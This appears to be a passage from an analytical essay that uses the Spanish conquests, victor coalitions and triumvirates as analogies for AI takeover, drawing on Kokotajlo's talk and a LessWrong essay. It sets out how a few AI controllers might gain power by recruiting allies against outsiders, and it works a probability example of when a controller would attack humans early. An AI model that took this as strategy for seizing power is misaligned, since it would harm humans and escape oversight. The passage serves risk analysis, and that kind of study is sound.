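Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and no permission to conquer it. The Spanish governor of Cuba sent a force twice as large to arrest him. Cortés defeated it, added the survivors to his own army and went on to overthrow the Aztec Empire. In Peru, Francisco Pizarro's Spaniards fought a civil war among themselves before completing the conquest. The Inca ruler Manco Inca wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake the capital.

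Kokotajlo asks why local rulers did not exploit the Spaniards' quarrels with one another as successfully as the Spaniards exploited local quarrels. He suggests the Spaniards were better at strategy and diplomacy, but he thinks other factors mattered more and that the Spaniards were presumably united in the ways that counted. This leaves the most important step of the argument unexplained. Part of the answer may be that Spaniards who lost to other Spaniards could join the winner, as the men sent to arrest Cortés did. Their quarrels could then change who led the conquest without weakening it much.

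The conquered peoples were also deeply divided. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies, many of whom resented Aztec rule. Kokotajlo's talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* describes conquest as a largely diplomatic process in which each victory persuades more people to obey the victor and help win the next battle. A few controllers could gain power in the same way by recruiting some outsiders against others.

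Helping the Spaniards was risky, because they later broke their treaties with their allies and took control of the whole region. But a reader of the talk pointed out that the Tlaxcalans, who had been essential to Cortés, kept a favoured status and were treated better than other peoples.

The evidence has weaknesses. Kokotajlo is not a historian, and when readers objected that disease was largely responsible for the conquests, he conceded the point, then withdrew the concession after further reading. He also estimates that perhaps six to twelve other expeditions found little and that their members died of hunger or other causes, as nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro. Looking only at the famous successes makes conquest by a small, divided group seem easier than it was.

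The LessWrong essay *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* draws a more hopeful lesson from the same events. Cortés attacked early because he didn't want another European to conquer the Aztecs first, and with slightly different luck he would have lost. Competing AI systems might also attack humans before they are strong enough to be sure of winning.

Suppose a controller acting alone has a 40% chance of defeating the outsiders now, 60% in a year and 80% in two years. Without rivals, it would wait two years. But if there is more than a one in three chance each year that a rival will strike first and leave it nothing, its best choice is to attack now, even though it will probably fail. Rivalry among controllers could therefore give outsiders a real chance to win the first war. They would still have to use that victory well, because according to the essay, the Aztecs could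 not have held off a determined European effort forever.

### How far the cases carry over

Famous cases are a biased sample because an alliance that ends in betrayal makes a better story than one that slowly loses its purpose. Phillips and Wolford avoid this bias by counting all winning coalitions, but even a full count doesn't tell us what would happen to a coalition chosen at random. Ke and colleagues point out that alliances arise from particular conflicts, which makes it hard to separate the effects of an alliance from the reasons it formed. States that expect a partner to attack them later may refuse to join, so the coalitions that form could be safer than average. But a desperate state will join almost anyone, which could make them more dangerous than average.

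Leaders in all these cases also depended on people who might not obey. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup they were meant to support collapsed. Automated forces would remove this restraint on a controller that wanted to attack a partner. Sudan may be the closest precedent, because Hemedti had a large force that answered to him personally and had its own funding. But AI systems that followed orders exactly would be less likely than human soldiers to start a war their leaders did not want.

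Human leaders die, which can break up a coalition. Ke and colleagues mention Rome's two triumvirates, in which three men shared power and later turned on each other. Caesar, Pompey and Crassus cooperated until Crassus died in battle in 53 BC, and four years later Caesar and Pompey were at war. This fits the idea that a third member can protect two rivals from each other. The later triumvirate fits it less well, because Octavian pushed Lepidus aside in 36 BC while Antony was still powerful, and defeated Antony five years later. AI systems would not die of old age or in battle, so both a balance among three of them and the rule of a single survivor might last longer.

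The 46% rate of war among victors may be too high for controllers that have nuclear weapons, because no state had them for 130 of the years since 1815. The Cold War suggests that such weapons make war between former allies less likely, but it is a single case, and both sides came close to disaster. The rate may be too low for controllers whose relative power changes within months, because few historical coalitions faced shifts that fast.

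None of the victors had an enforcer that was impartial, well informed and strong enough to act. The Tsar came closest in theory, but he had his own interests and did not compel either side to accept a ruling. A working AI enforcer might have stopped Bulgaria's attack and made Serbia leave the land it had promised not to claim. But it would first have had to decide whether Serbia's extra help in the war entitled Serbia to a larger share, and the treaty gave no rule for that.
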